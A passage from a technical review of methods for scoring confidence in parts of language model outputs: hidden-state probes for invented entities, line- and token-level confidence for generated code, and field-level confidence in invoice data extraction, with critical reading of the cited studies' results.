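| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, the LoRA probe finds 72% of the invented entities and semantic entropy finds 39%, with thresholds set so that each wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 entities were invented, the probe would flag 144 of those 200, along with 80 sound ones. Asking the model whether a sentence in its answer contained a hallucination worked much worse, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers.

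The HealthBench result is encouraging because the probes saw none of its prompts in training, although LongFact++ also covers medicine. MATH is further from the training data, but its solutions have no marked entities, so Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest token score. The MATH result therefore shows that the probe can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but not that it can locate the mistaken step.

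The probes' advantage over untrained scores is less consistent outside long factual answers. On Llama-3.1-8B's short answers, plain entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. On the same model's mathematics answers, semantic entropy and the linear probe both had an AUROC of about 0.85.

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but they are a poor substitute for training probes that will be used on long answers. Probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. This suggests caution about Amit and colleagues' proposal to train confidence functions on SALT, at least if the functions are meant for prose.

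The gap of 0.16 between the linear probe and the untrained scores on LongFact is large, but the comparison has weaknesses. Semantic entropy, one of the baselines, suits a date better than a phrase such as "she worked with", which has many true continuations. The comparison also omits claim-response entailment, the sampling method that did well in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues.

Length may also contribute, because a longer entity has more tokens and so more chances of a high maximum. Claude tended to select longer phrases when it couldn't attribute an error to a single name, so invented entities may be longer on average. Perplexity and entropy use the same maximum and would benefit too, but testing a score based on length alone would show how much of the 0.87 length explains. The type of entity seems to matter less, since Llama-3.1-8B's probes had similar AUROCs for people, dates, organizations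 and other common types.

Obeso and colleagues also report AUROC only for entities pooled across 1,000 answers. Part of the probes' score may come from detecting which answers are about obscure subjects, where many entities are wrong.

### False relations and lost answers

Many factual errors involve a false relation between real things. One phrase Claude selected was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are both real, but the person may have been elected in a different year or not at all. Claude sometimes selects the whole phrase in such cases, which catches more errors but loses some of the clear boundaries that made entities attractive to check. The probes also don't target faulty reasoning or text that contradicts a supplied document.

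Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use. They tested the probes on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, by stopping the model and having it decline to answer whenever any token scored above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B then answered 19% of the questions instead of 76%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 28% to 50%. Wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. Across the five models tested, the number of correct answers fell by 46% to 71%.

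Correcting a flagged entity may be better than abandoning the answer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the LongFact++ prompts to build a system that does this for Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds where each entity begins and ends, and another estimates whether it is invented. The earlier evaluation had no probe for finding boundaries. It took them from Claude, so it didn't count false alarms on the words between entities. When the second probe flags an entity, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Further probes score its attempts, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards.

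The complete system produced 58% fewer invented entities than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model inventing less, 13 from fixing flagged entities, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it. The last result fits the editing experiments on SALT, where fixing earlier units made later ones more likely to be correct.

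### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of features of the hidden state. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small multilayer network and trained both kinds of probe on the LongFact labels, using Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Linear probe AUROC | Nonlinear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
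| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| LongFact++ | 0.889 | 0.940 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 |

The nonlinear probe did better on three of the four tests, but these figures need caution. They are for single tokens, so they aren't comparable with the entity scores of Obeso and colleagues. The paper's table also gives identical values for AUROC and accuracy in every row, which can't be right for both. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 on LongFact, worse than guessing, whereas Obeso and colleagues found at least 0.71 for both of their main models. Liang and Wang also introduced a new loss function, and removing its main term lowered AUROC by 0.37, so the choice of loss may matter more than the probe's architecture.

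Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a linear probe matched or beat twelve more complex designs at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They gave three models correct and incorrect answers to read, and took the hidden state at the last token. The probe, which was strongly regularized to keep its weights small, reached an AUROC of 0.95. Scoring answers only by their position along the direction between the average hidden states for correct and incorrect answers gave 0.83, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

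Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Liang and Wang to the difference between reading prepared answers and scoring tokens that a model has written freely. Their explanation is plausible, but neither study settles the question for entities. A well-regularized linear probe is a sensible starting point because it needs little compute and has less capacity to memorize the training labels.

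### Reading another model's text

Obeso and colleagues also tested each model's LoRA probe on answers by the other four models. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better, and all probes found errors more easily in text by smaller models.

This result makes it less clear that a probe detects uncertainty in the model that wrote the text. Suppose Llama gives 1958 and 1959 similar probabilities and writes 1959. Gemma processes only the finished text, so its hidden states may reflect whether 1959 fits what Gemma has learned, but they contain no record of Llama's uncertainty. A probe that works almost as well on Gemma may therefore detect content that seems implausible to a well-informed reader.

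Doubt could still be part of the signal if models tend to be unsure about the same things. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), using probes that read only the question and predict whether a given model will answer it correctly. Over whole test sets, probes trained on another model's hidden states often did as well as probes trained on the model's own. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's correctness can usually predict the other's. On questions where only one of the two was right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A model's hidden states therefore seem to carry a little information about its own correctness that another model's lack, but only for remembered facts.

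Other studies support using a separate model to read the text. In *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported text, probes on Qwen3-4B located errors in other models' answers with a character-level AUROC of 0.76. A Qwen3-4B model trained to mark the errors directly had the same AUROC but matched their exact boundaries better. *Grounding Probes* (2026) concludes that detection from hidden states doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text. It concerns answers based on a source document, and it doesn't compare results with those from the writing model's own hidden states, so it can't show how much that access would add.

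For an operator, transfer is useful because an open model can check text from a closed one at the cost of an extra reading.

### What hidden states add to token probability

Perplexity isn't fitted to any labels, so the probes' lead over it could come from their training, the hidden states or both. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) separated these effects on questions about company filings. Three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters each gave one numerical answer per question and then eight more samples. Wang focused on answers where all eight samples agreed, since repeated sampling can't reveal an error in those cases. On the larger dataset, FinQA, between 15% and 23% of these answers were wrong.

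Among such answers, a linear probe had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single score based on token probabilities or the model's own true-or-false verdict. On FinQA the probe also beat a trained combination of those scores by 0.11 to 0.16, so training alone doesn't explain its advantage. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about errors that the output probabilities lack.

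Some of the probe's performance doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In a pilot test, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached 0.63 by using surface features of the text. A probe that read the trained model before it began to answer also recovered most of the advantage. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is, which wouldn't help locate a wrong entity within an answer. The advantage also disappeared when the training and test questions came from different datasets.

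In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for information that appears only after an answer is complete. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and state its confidence, then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct and let it answer again. They trained probes on the hidden state at the line break just after the first answer. The model computes this state before it reads the request to check the answer.

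Among wrong answers, the original token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.48 for predicting whether the model would recognize its mistake, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.96 for the probe. The hidden state evidently contains information about how good the answer is that the token probabilities lack. To test whether the model uses this hidden-state information, Kumaran and colleagues removed the information about the answer from the input, which nearly eliminated error detection. Restoring the hidden state only at the line break, in a middle layer, recovered about 74% of the lost error detection.

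However, the 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, and the model judged 68% of its wrong answers to be correct. Even a probe that predicted every verdict would miss those errors. The probe also only weakly predicted whether a changed answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61, against 0.48 for a combination of the model's outputs. For entities, the most useful finding may be where the signal appears. Obeso and colleagues score only the tokens inside an entity, so a probe that also read the token after it might catch more errors, with a delay of one token.

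### Truth or familiarity

A probe might also detect how well the model knows a subject rather than whether its statement is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests this by separating two kinds of error. In the first, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. In the second, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say that he was born there, using the same association that lets it correctly say that he studied there.

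To sort real errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. They then tested how well different scores separated each kind of error from Llama-3-8B's correct answers.

| Score | AUROC for unassociated errors | AUROC for associated errors |
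|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The probe does better than token probability on both kinds of error, so it detects something beyond confidence. But most of its success comes from cases where the model has little knowledge. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, and about 29% among the most popular subjects. The probe is therefore weakest on the well-known people and places that users often ask about. Cheang and colleagues used short factual completions, so the proportions may differ in long answers.

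Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found an even sharper contrast in four Polish models. Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even in the smallest model. Under strict grading, that model reliably answered none of the questions about 42 famous athletes, and the largest model reliably answered 19. Separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes was much harder, and the results varied widely between models. The sample is small, but it shows that a probe can detect famous names almost perfectly in a model that can't reliably answer questions about those people.

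Probes may also score well on the labels of Obeso and colleagues by measuring familiarity. When Claude's search finds no evidence for an entity, Claude marks it as lacking sufficient information, and the study counts it as invented. A true but obscure detail is hard to find on the web and unfamiliar to the model, so a probe that only measured familiarity would be marked correct for flagging it. Scoring these entities separately from those the search contradicted would show how much this affects the results.

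As a further check, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its subject, length and keywords. It recommends this comparison before treating the probe as evidence of what a model knows about itself. For entities, the equivalent would be a classifier given the entity and the surrounding text but not the hidden states. Obeso and colleagues report no such baseline, so it remains unclear how much of the 0.87 depends on hidden states and how much on recognizing the kinds of detail that models often invent.

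## Confidence for single lines and tokens of program code

Researchers can automatically label a program as correct or incorrect by running it on test inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. This involves much less guesswork than labelling prose, but a failed test applies only to the whole program. If a 30-line function returns the wrong number, the test doesn't show which line to change, and most of the lines may be correct. Training or evaluating a confidence score for lines or tokens therefore requires another source of labels.

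### Labels from repairs

One way to label lines and tokens as right or wrong is to repair the program and mark as wrong whatever the repair changes. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, used this method to label about 270,000 tokens. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write Python functions for 1,775 problems. Most were self-contained exercises, but 200 came from RepoCod, a set of tasks from popular GitHub projects.

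When a program failed its tests, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, tried to repair it, given details of the failing tests and a reference solution where one existed. From the repairs that passed every test, Gros and Devanbu chose the one that changed or inserted the fewest lines. If no repair worked, they compared the program with the reference solution, or dropped the program if there was none. The table shows the outcome for GPT-4o, with the average share of tokens changed in brackets.

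| Source of problems | Failed programs | Repaired by a model | Compared with reference | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25 | 22 (16%) | 2 (47%) | 1 |
| MBPP+ | 83 | 54 (18%) | 26 (71%) | 3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 694 | 293 (46%) | 0 | 401 |
| RepoCod | 151 | 65 (28%) | 84 (64%) | 2 |

In one HumanEval+ program, which rotates the digits of a number, the only mistake was a ">=". The repair changes that token, so only the token and its line count as wrong. Many other repairs are closer to rewrites. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the smallest successful repair changed nearly half of the tokens on average. Almost all the dropped programs come from LiveCodeBench, so the dataset leaves out many of the failures that were hardest to repair.

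A token counts as right only if it also appears in the repaired version with nothing inserted directly before it, and a line counts as right only if all its tokens do. If a statement is missing, the token just after the gap therefore counts as wrong. This is more precise than the position matching in SALT, where one omission can make every later unit count as wrong.

The definition works less well when several repairs are possible. Suppose a function for the average of a list sets `n = len(xs) - 1` on one line and returns `sum(xs) / n` on the next. Changing the first line to `n = len(xs)` fixes the function, but so does changing the second to `return sum(xs) / (n + 1)`. Both repairs change one line, so the label depends on which one the repairing model wrote. If the function has ten lines, giving these two the same low confidence and the other eight high confidence correctly locates the fault.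 But the AUROC within the function would be only 0.94, and flagging one of the two lines at random would match the label only half the time.

Repair labels therefore measure whether a line will be edited, which isn't quite the same as whether it is wrong. The mismatch is larger when a program is compared with a reference solution, because harmless differences in names or structure count as errors. Gros and Devanbu accept that their repairs are only approximately minimal, and suspect that no general procedure can determine whether a repair is the smallest possible. Collecting several repairs per program and recording how often each line changes would show the ambiguity better.

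### The Brier score and the Brier skill score

Gros and Devanbu wanted confidence scores that programmers could treat as probabilities. One of their main measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in unit i, and oᵢ is 1 if the unit is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the unit is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong.

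The Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate b, the share of units that are correct. Giving every unit a confidence of b produces a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.16 if 80% of units are correct but only about 0.01 if 99% are. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over this constant forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / [b(1 − b)]

A perfect forecast scores 1, the constant forecast scores 0, and any forecast worse than the constant one has a negative score. The table compares three forecasts for ten lines of code, eight of which are correct. The third forecast gives 0.9 to eight lines, seven of them correct, and 0.4 to the other two, one of them correct.

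| Forecast | Brier score | Brier skill score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every line | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for every line | 0.20 | -0.23 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for eight lines, 0.4 for two | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The first forecast has a perfect ECE, as any constant forecast at the base rate does, but only the third has positive skill.

An informative confidence score can still have a negative skill score if its values are poorly scaled. Gros and Devanbu therefore also report results after Platt scaling, which replaces each confidence p with σ(wp + c), where σ is the logistic function and w and c are constants fitted to labelled examples. If w is positive, this rescales the confidences without changing their order.

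### Probes, repeated samples and prompts

As a baseline, Gros and Devanbu scored each line by the lowest probability among its tokens. They compared this with three other signals.

Their probes use the hidden states of a model that reads the finished program, either the 0.5B or 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder. A learned projection reduces each token's middle-layer hidden state to 32 numbers. To score a line, the probe takes the maximum of each number over the line's tokens and passes the 32 maxima to a logistic regression. The same calculation works for a token, a line or a whole program, and training minimizes the Brier score at all three levels together.

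For the sampling method, the model writes the program once without randomness and five more times with it. A text-comparison tool aligns each of the five versions with the first, and a token's confidence is the share of the five that match it. A line's confidence is the average over its tokens. For example, if four tokens in a five-token line match in every version and the comparison operator matches in only two, the operator scores 0.4 and the line scores 0.88. Using the lowest token score instead of the average barely changed the results after scaling.

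The third signal comes from prompting the model to reason about its program and then give a probability for each line. Each token gets the probability given for its line.

The table gives the AUROC followed by the Brier skill score after Platt scaling.

| Method | GPT-4o, lines | GPT-4o, tokens | Qwen 7B, lines | Qwen 7B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 / 0.03 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.52 / 0.00 |
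| Repeated samples | 0.72 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.13 | 0.74 / 0.17 |
| Prompt for line scores | 0.75 / 0.17 | 0.72 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.65 / 0.04 |
| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.74 / 0.14 | 0.82 / 0.31 | 0.77 / 0.21 |
| Probe on the 7B model | 0.78 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.33 | 0.79 / 0.25 |

Token probability is only slightly better than guessing. Before scaling, its skill score for lines was -0.34 for GPT-4o and -1.18 for Qwen. Scaling reduces its ECE for lines to 0.01, but the skill scores show that it does so by giving nearly every line the base rate.

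The probes do best throughout, and the probe on the 0.5B model works nearly as well on GPT-4o's code as the one on the 7B model. This fits the evidence from named entities that a probe can check text another model wrote. However, Gros and Devanbu chose the probe's design after trying many options and had no separate test set, so the results may slightly favour the probes.

### Finding faulty lines or faulty programs

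These results pool the tokens and lines of all programs, so a score can show skill without locating any errors. Every token in a passing program counts as right, while a large share of the tokens in a failing program may be wrong. Gros and Devanbu's counts for GPT-4o imply that about 30% of all tokens are wrong, ranging from 2% in HumanEval+ to 49% in RepoCod. A forecast based only on a problem's dataset would have a token-level skill of about 0.06.

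A forecast that used the test results to identify failing programs, and gave every token in them the same confidence, would have a skill of roughly 0.2, about as high as the best probe's 0.17 for GPT-4o. The probe has no access to the test results, so its skill may come from both identifying failing programs and locating the errors in them. Measuring AUROC within each failing program would separate the two, but Gros and Devanbu don't report it.

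Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used labels from repairs to test separately how well classifiers predict that a program will fail and how well they identify wrong lines. Classifiers trained on the hidden state of a single token, usually near the end of the answer, were good at predicting failure. On LiveCodeBench, their AUROC reached 0.90 for programs by Qwen3-Coder. On BigCodeBench, where programs have to use many software libraries, the best AUROC for each of the four models was between 0.64 and 0.73 with short instructions. Identifying wrong lines in a mixture of passing and failing programs was much harder than predicting failure.

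When Klassert tested only failing programs, the three most suspicious lines included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting. This is promising, but the hit rate also depends on the length of the program and the number of faulty lines. Three lines picked at random from a twenty-line program would include a faulty one 15% of the time if one line is faulty, and 60% of the time if five are. Klassert suggests first screening whole programs and then ranking the lines of the suspicious ones.

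Human labels are an alternative to repairs. In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of programs whose faulty lines people had marked. They trained a model to recognize faulty programs, used a probe to reconstruct each program's syntax tree from the model's hidden states, and compared the result with the real tree. The matches and differences indicated which syntax the model relied on, and the method ranked the lines accordingly. The top-ranked line was faulty in 43% of cases, and the top five included a faulty line in 74%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Klassert's because the programs and labels differ.

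### Results on unfamiliar problems

Gros and Devanbu also trained probes on three sets of problems and tested them on the fourth. The table shows the Brier skill scores for GPT-4o's lines, with the Platt constants refitted on each test set.

| Test set | Token probability | Probe on the 0.5B model | Repeated samples | Prompt for line scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
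| MBPP+ | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| RepoCod | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The probe's skill falls from 0.19 on the pooled data to 0.08 or less. Part of the fall comes from unfamiliar problems and part from comparing each set with its own base rate, which gives the probe no credit for recognizing where a problem came from. The prompt works best on the three sets of exercises, though HumanEval+ has only 24 faulty programs. It is almost useless on RepoCod, the most realistic set, where repeated sampling works clearly better.

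The labels may exaggerate that lead. For more than half of the faulty RepoCod programs, the labels come from a comparison with the reference solution, which counts harmless differences as errors. Repeated samples are also likely to differ where code can reasonably be written in several ways. The sampling method could therefore score well partly by flagging code that has valid alternatives rather than code that is wrong.

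*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for whole programs by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether pairs of programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. On LiveCodeBench, the share of ten samples equivalent to the original program had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 across five models, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 for the program's lowest token probability. The method can't indicate which line is wrong because it compares complete programs.

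The probes also transferred weakly from code to prose. Gros and Devanbu took a probe trained only on code and applied it to 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of correct and incorrect answers to questions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.72, and a skill of 0.07 after new Platt scaling. The test used whole answers, so it doesn't show that the probe could find a wrong claim within an answer.

### The least confident tokens in a program

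Averaging token probabilities over a program may hide a few doubtful tokens among hundreds of routine ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, therefore looked at the least confident 10% of tokens in each program. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average probability of these tokens in passing and failing programs.

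| Model | HumanEval+: passing | HumanEval+: failing | BigCodeBench: passing | BigCodeBench: failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.703 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.642 | 0.607 | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| OpenCoder | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.619 | 0.559 | 0.455 | 0.574 |

On HumanEval+, the least confident tokens have slightly higher probability in passing programs than in failing ones, but the differences are smaller than the spread within each group. On BigCodeBench, confidence is higher in failing programs for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. For each model, none of the 10% of programs with the highest average confidence (about 114) passed, whereas a random selection of the same size would be expected to include seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder.

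The same study shows why a Brier score should be read alongside the base rate. Platt scaling reduced the Brier score of CodeLlama's average confidence on BigCodeBench from 0.856 to 0.061. Only 75 of CodeLlama's 1,140 programs passed, so giving every program a confidence of 0.066 would also score about 0.061, and the skill score after scaling was 0.001.

These labels apply to whole programs, so the study doesn't test whether the least confident tokens are near the mistake. Those tokens could still help locate the mistake in a program that has already failed its tests. The token-level results of Gros and Devanbu make this seem unlikely to work well, but their pooled AUROC isn't conclusive either.

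In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried three similar scores on tasks where a model edits existing code, such as fixing a bug or responding to a reviewer's comment. The simplest is the lowest token probability in the output. The second, lowest-K token probability, sorts the probabilities from low to high, finds the point where they level off, and averages those before it, so the number averaged, K, varies from one output to the next.

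The third score, attention-weighted uncertainty, gives priority to tokens that strongly influence later ones. It ranks tokens by w(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and w is 1 plus the attention it receives from later tokens, then averages the probabilities of the top K. For example, a token with p = 0.5 and w = 1.1 has a weighted uncertainty of 0.55, while one with p = 0.7 and w = 2.5 has 0.75. The second token ranks first despite its higher probability because a mistake there could affect more of the code.

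These scores focus on individual tokens, but the correctness labels are for whole outputs. Depending on the test, an output counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly, moved the code closer to the reference, or passed a set of automatic checks. The study therefore shows how to summarize token probabilities for a whole edit, but it doesn't show whether the selected tokens are wrong.

Across 14 models, the lowest token probability gave the best results overall after Platt scaling, and attention weighting added little to lowest-K. Averages over the whole output often gave nearly the same confidence for every edit. But for edits made in response to reviewers' comments, these averages ranked correct edits above incorrect ones more reliably than scores based on a few tokens did. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the many acceptable ways of responding to a comment, which lower the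 probability of any one choice even when it is correct.

### Why a gap between averages does not locate an error

A confidence score may help little in finding an error even if it is lower, on average, for wrong tokens than for correct ones, which is the evidence studies often give for such a score. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) show this in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Such a model can give each visible token a probability based on the text on both sides.

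Zhang and colleagues took correct programs, replaced one to five tokens with others of the same type, such as one operator with another, and kept only the programs that then failed their tests. These labels are much cleaner than those from repairs because they record exactly which tokens were changed. The table covers programs with one changed token. The top-1 hit rate is how often that token had the lowest confidence in the program, and the top-5 hit rate is how often it was among the five lowest.

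| Model | Average confidence gap | Top-1 hit rate | Top-5 hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 0.578 | 0.094 | 0.590 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.235 | 0.178 | 0.770 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 0.147 | 0.509 |

Dream-7B has by far the largest gap but the lowest top-1 hit rate. This can happen because the average depends mostly on the many easy tokens, while the hit rate depends on the few correct tokens with the lowest confidence. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, and the only wrong one has a confidence of 0.30. Of the correct tokens, 95 have a confidence of 0.98 and four have 0.05, perhaps because they are arbitrary variable names. The gap is 0.64 and the AUROC within the program is 0.96, but someone checking tokens from lowest to highest confidence would look at four correct ones before reaching the error.

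A small gap in confidence between correct and wrong tokens can be enough to find an error by ranking. If every correct token had a confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 and the wrong one had 0.90, the gap would be less than 0.10, but the wrong token would still come first in a list sorted from lowest confidence to highest.

Poor localization can make automatic correction harmful. When Dream-7B repeatedly replaced its low-confidence tokens, 78% of single-error programs passed after one round but 73% passed after four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model overwriting correct tokens while leaving errors in place.

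Zhang and colleagues also found that further training helps the model find errors. Ordinary training for these models covers only the hidden tokens, so it doesn't train them to give wrong visible tokens a low probability. Zhang and colleagues replaced some visible tokens with random ones and trained Open-dCoder-0.5B to predict the originals. On HumanEval programs, this found errors more often than the same amount of ordinary training, however many of the lowest-confidence tokens they checked. The advantage was smaller, but still present, when the planted errors were plausible according to the original model. Such errors are probably closer to the mistakes a model makes when it writes code.

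## Confidence for single fields in data extracted from documents

Companies use language models to copy information from invoices, insurance claims and forms into databases. The model usually writes its answer as JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value, such as "total" with "1,800.00". Each field is already an atomic unit, so nobody has to split the answer into claims or repair it to find the wrong part. A program can compare each value with the one a person recorded, but it needs a suitable rule for each field. Ferguson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExtractBench* that an ID number has to match exactly, a quantity needs some tolerance, and names need to be compared by meaning.

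### How a model can be sure of a misread value

Extraction often starts with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text. If the OCR software misreads a digit, the wrong digit becomes part of the model's input. The model then copies that digit and assigns it a high probability, because copying the input is correct in this task.

Models that read the image directly can fail in a different way, by writing what they expect to see. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered words on printed pages and had 15 systems transcribe them (*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*). When the letters inside a word were in the wrong order, Qwen3.5-4B restored the normal spelling 27% of the time and olmOCR-2-7B 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and the traditional OCR programs never did. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes models inventing characters to replace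 those hidden by blur or damage on identity cards and invoices. A separate OCR program is therefore a useful check, although the spelling test doesn't show how often models misread digits, which have no normal spelling to restore.

Suppose a smudge on an invoice makes the 8 in the total look like a 3. The table gives possible scores for five fields.

| Field | Printed value | Model's value | Token probability | OCR confidence at that spot |
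|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 20417 | 20417 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Date | 12 March | 12 March | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Net amount | 1,500.00 | 1,500.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Tax | 300.00 | 300.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Total | 1,800.00 | 1,300.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

The wrong total has the highest token probability but by far the lowest OCR confidence. The amounts also don't add up, since 1,500 plus 300 isn't 1,300, but this check can't show which of the three is wrong. Low OCR confidence doesn't prove an error either, since a model can read a smudged digit correctly. A trained confidence function can learn how much weight to give each signal.

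### Two readings and forty features

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) built ExtractConf, a trained function that scores confidence in each field GPT-4o extracts from a document. *HYCEDIS* (2022) had already combined several signals to check the output of older extraction networks on invoices. ExtractConf adds a second reading of the document by GPT-4o.

In the first reading, called Hunter, the prompt asks for each field by name, and GPT-4o tends to produce a value even if the field is missing. In the second, called Mapper, GPT-4o scans the whole document and lists the values it finds, so it tends to miss inconspicuous fields. If the two readings disagree, or only Hunter reports a value, that is a sign that the value may be wrong. In both readings GPT-4o also names the words near each value, which the engine uses to locate the value on the page. A separate OCR program, AWS Textract, supplies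 a position and a confidence score for every word.

| Group of signals | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Token statistics | 14 | average, spread and low values of the log-probabilities, and average and high values of the entropy, for each reading |
| OCR | 12 | OCR confidence for the field's label and value, whether the value appears in the OCR text, and how closely OCR text matches the label and value |
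| Agreement | 2 | whether the two readings gave the same value, and how similar the values are |
| Position | 7 | distance between the two readings' locations, and the sharpness, OCR confidence and matching words at each one |
| Field type | 5 | whether the field is a number, a date, a code, or short or long text |

The engine measures sharpness by how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, since these changes are more gradual in a blurred image. CatBoost then combines all 40 features using many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might lower the score when the two readings differ, and lower it further if the OCR confidence is also low.

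Kumar trained the engine on 1,072 fields from DocILE, a collection of real business invoices, and tested it on 267 others. GPT-4o had extracted 73% of the fields correctly. The engine's raw scores were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.199. Isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed accuracy without reversing the order of any two fields, reduced the ECE to 0.034.

### What each signal adds

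| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence stated by GPT-4o | 0.692 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 |
| Trained on position only | 0.814 |
| Trained on agreement between the two readings only | 0.828 |
| Trained on token statistics only | 0.880 |
| Trained on OCR signals only | 0.896 |
| Trained on everything except the second reading | 0.911 |
| Full engine | 0.928 |

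All the trained versions also take the field type as an input. The full engine performs much better than token probability and stated confidence, but most of its lead comes from training rather than from new signals. Training on token statistics and field type raises AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880, and everything else adds only 0.048. Fitting a function to token probabilities alone helped much less in the experiments with LARS, so the field type may account for a good part of the gain here. Some fields are harder than others, and a function that receives the field type can use this difference.

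Kumar removed only one signal from the full engine, the second reading, and AUROC fell by 0.017. The results for each other group alone don't show how much AUROC would fall without that group, because the groups' information may overlap. The test set has only about 71 wrong fields, so each AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02. The benefit of the second reading and the lead of OCR signals over token statistics are therefore both too small to be certain.

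By Kumar's definitions, the two most influential features measure how closely the OCR text matches the value GPT-4o extracted. Kumar concludes, partly from the influence of these features, that unreadable documents cause most errors. But the features don't measure legibility, and they could be low on a sharp page if GPT-4o reformatted a date.

One of Kumar's headline results, 99.1% accuracy after sending the least confident 20% of fields to a person, can't be right, because only 73.4% of all fields were correct. Even a perfect confidence score would give an accuracy of at most 73.4/80, or about 92%, on the remaining 80%. Elsewhere Kumar gives 99.1% as the accuracy of the top confidence band, which is possible if that band is smaller.

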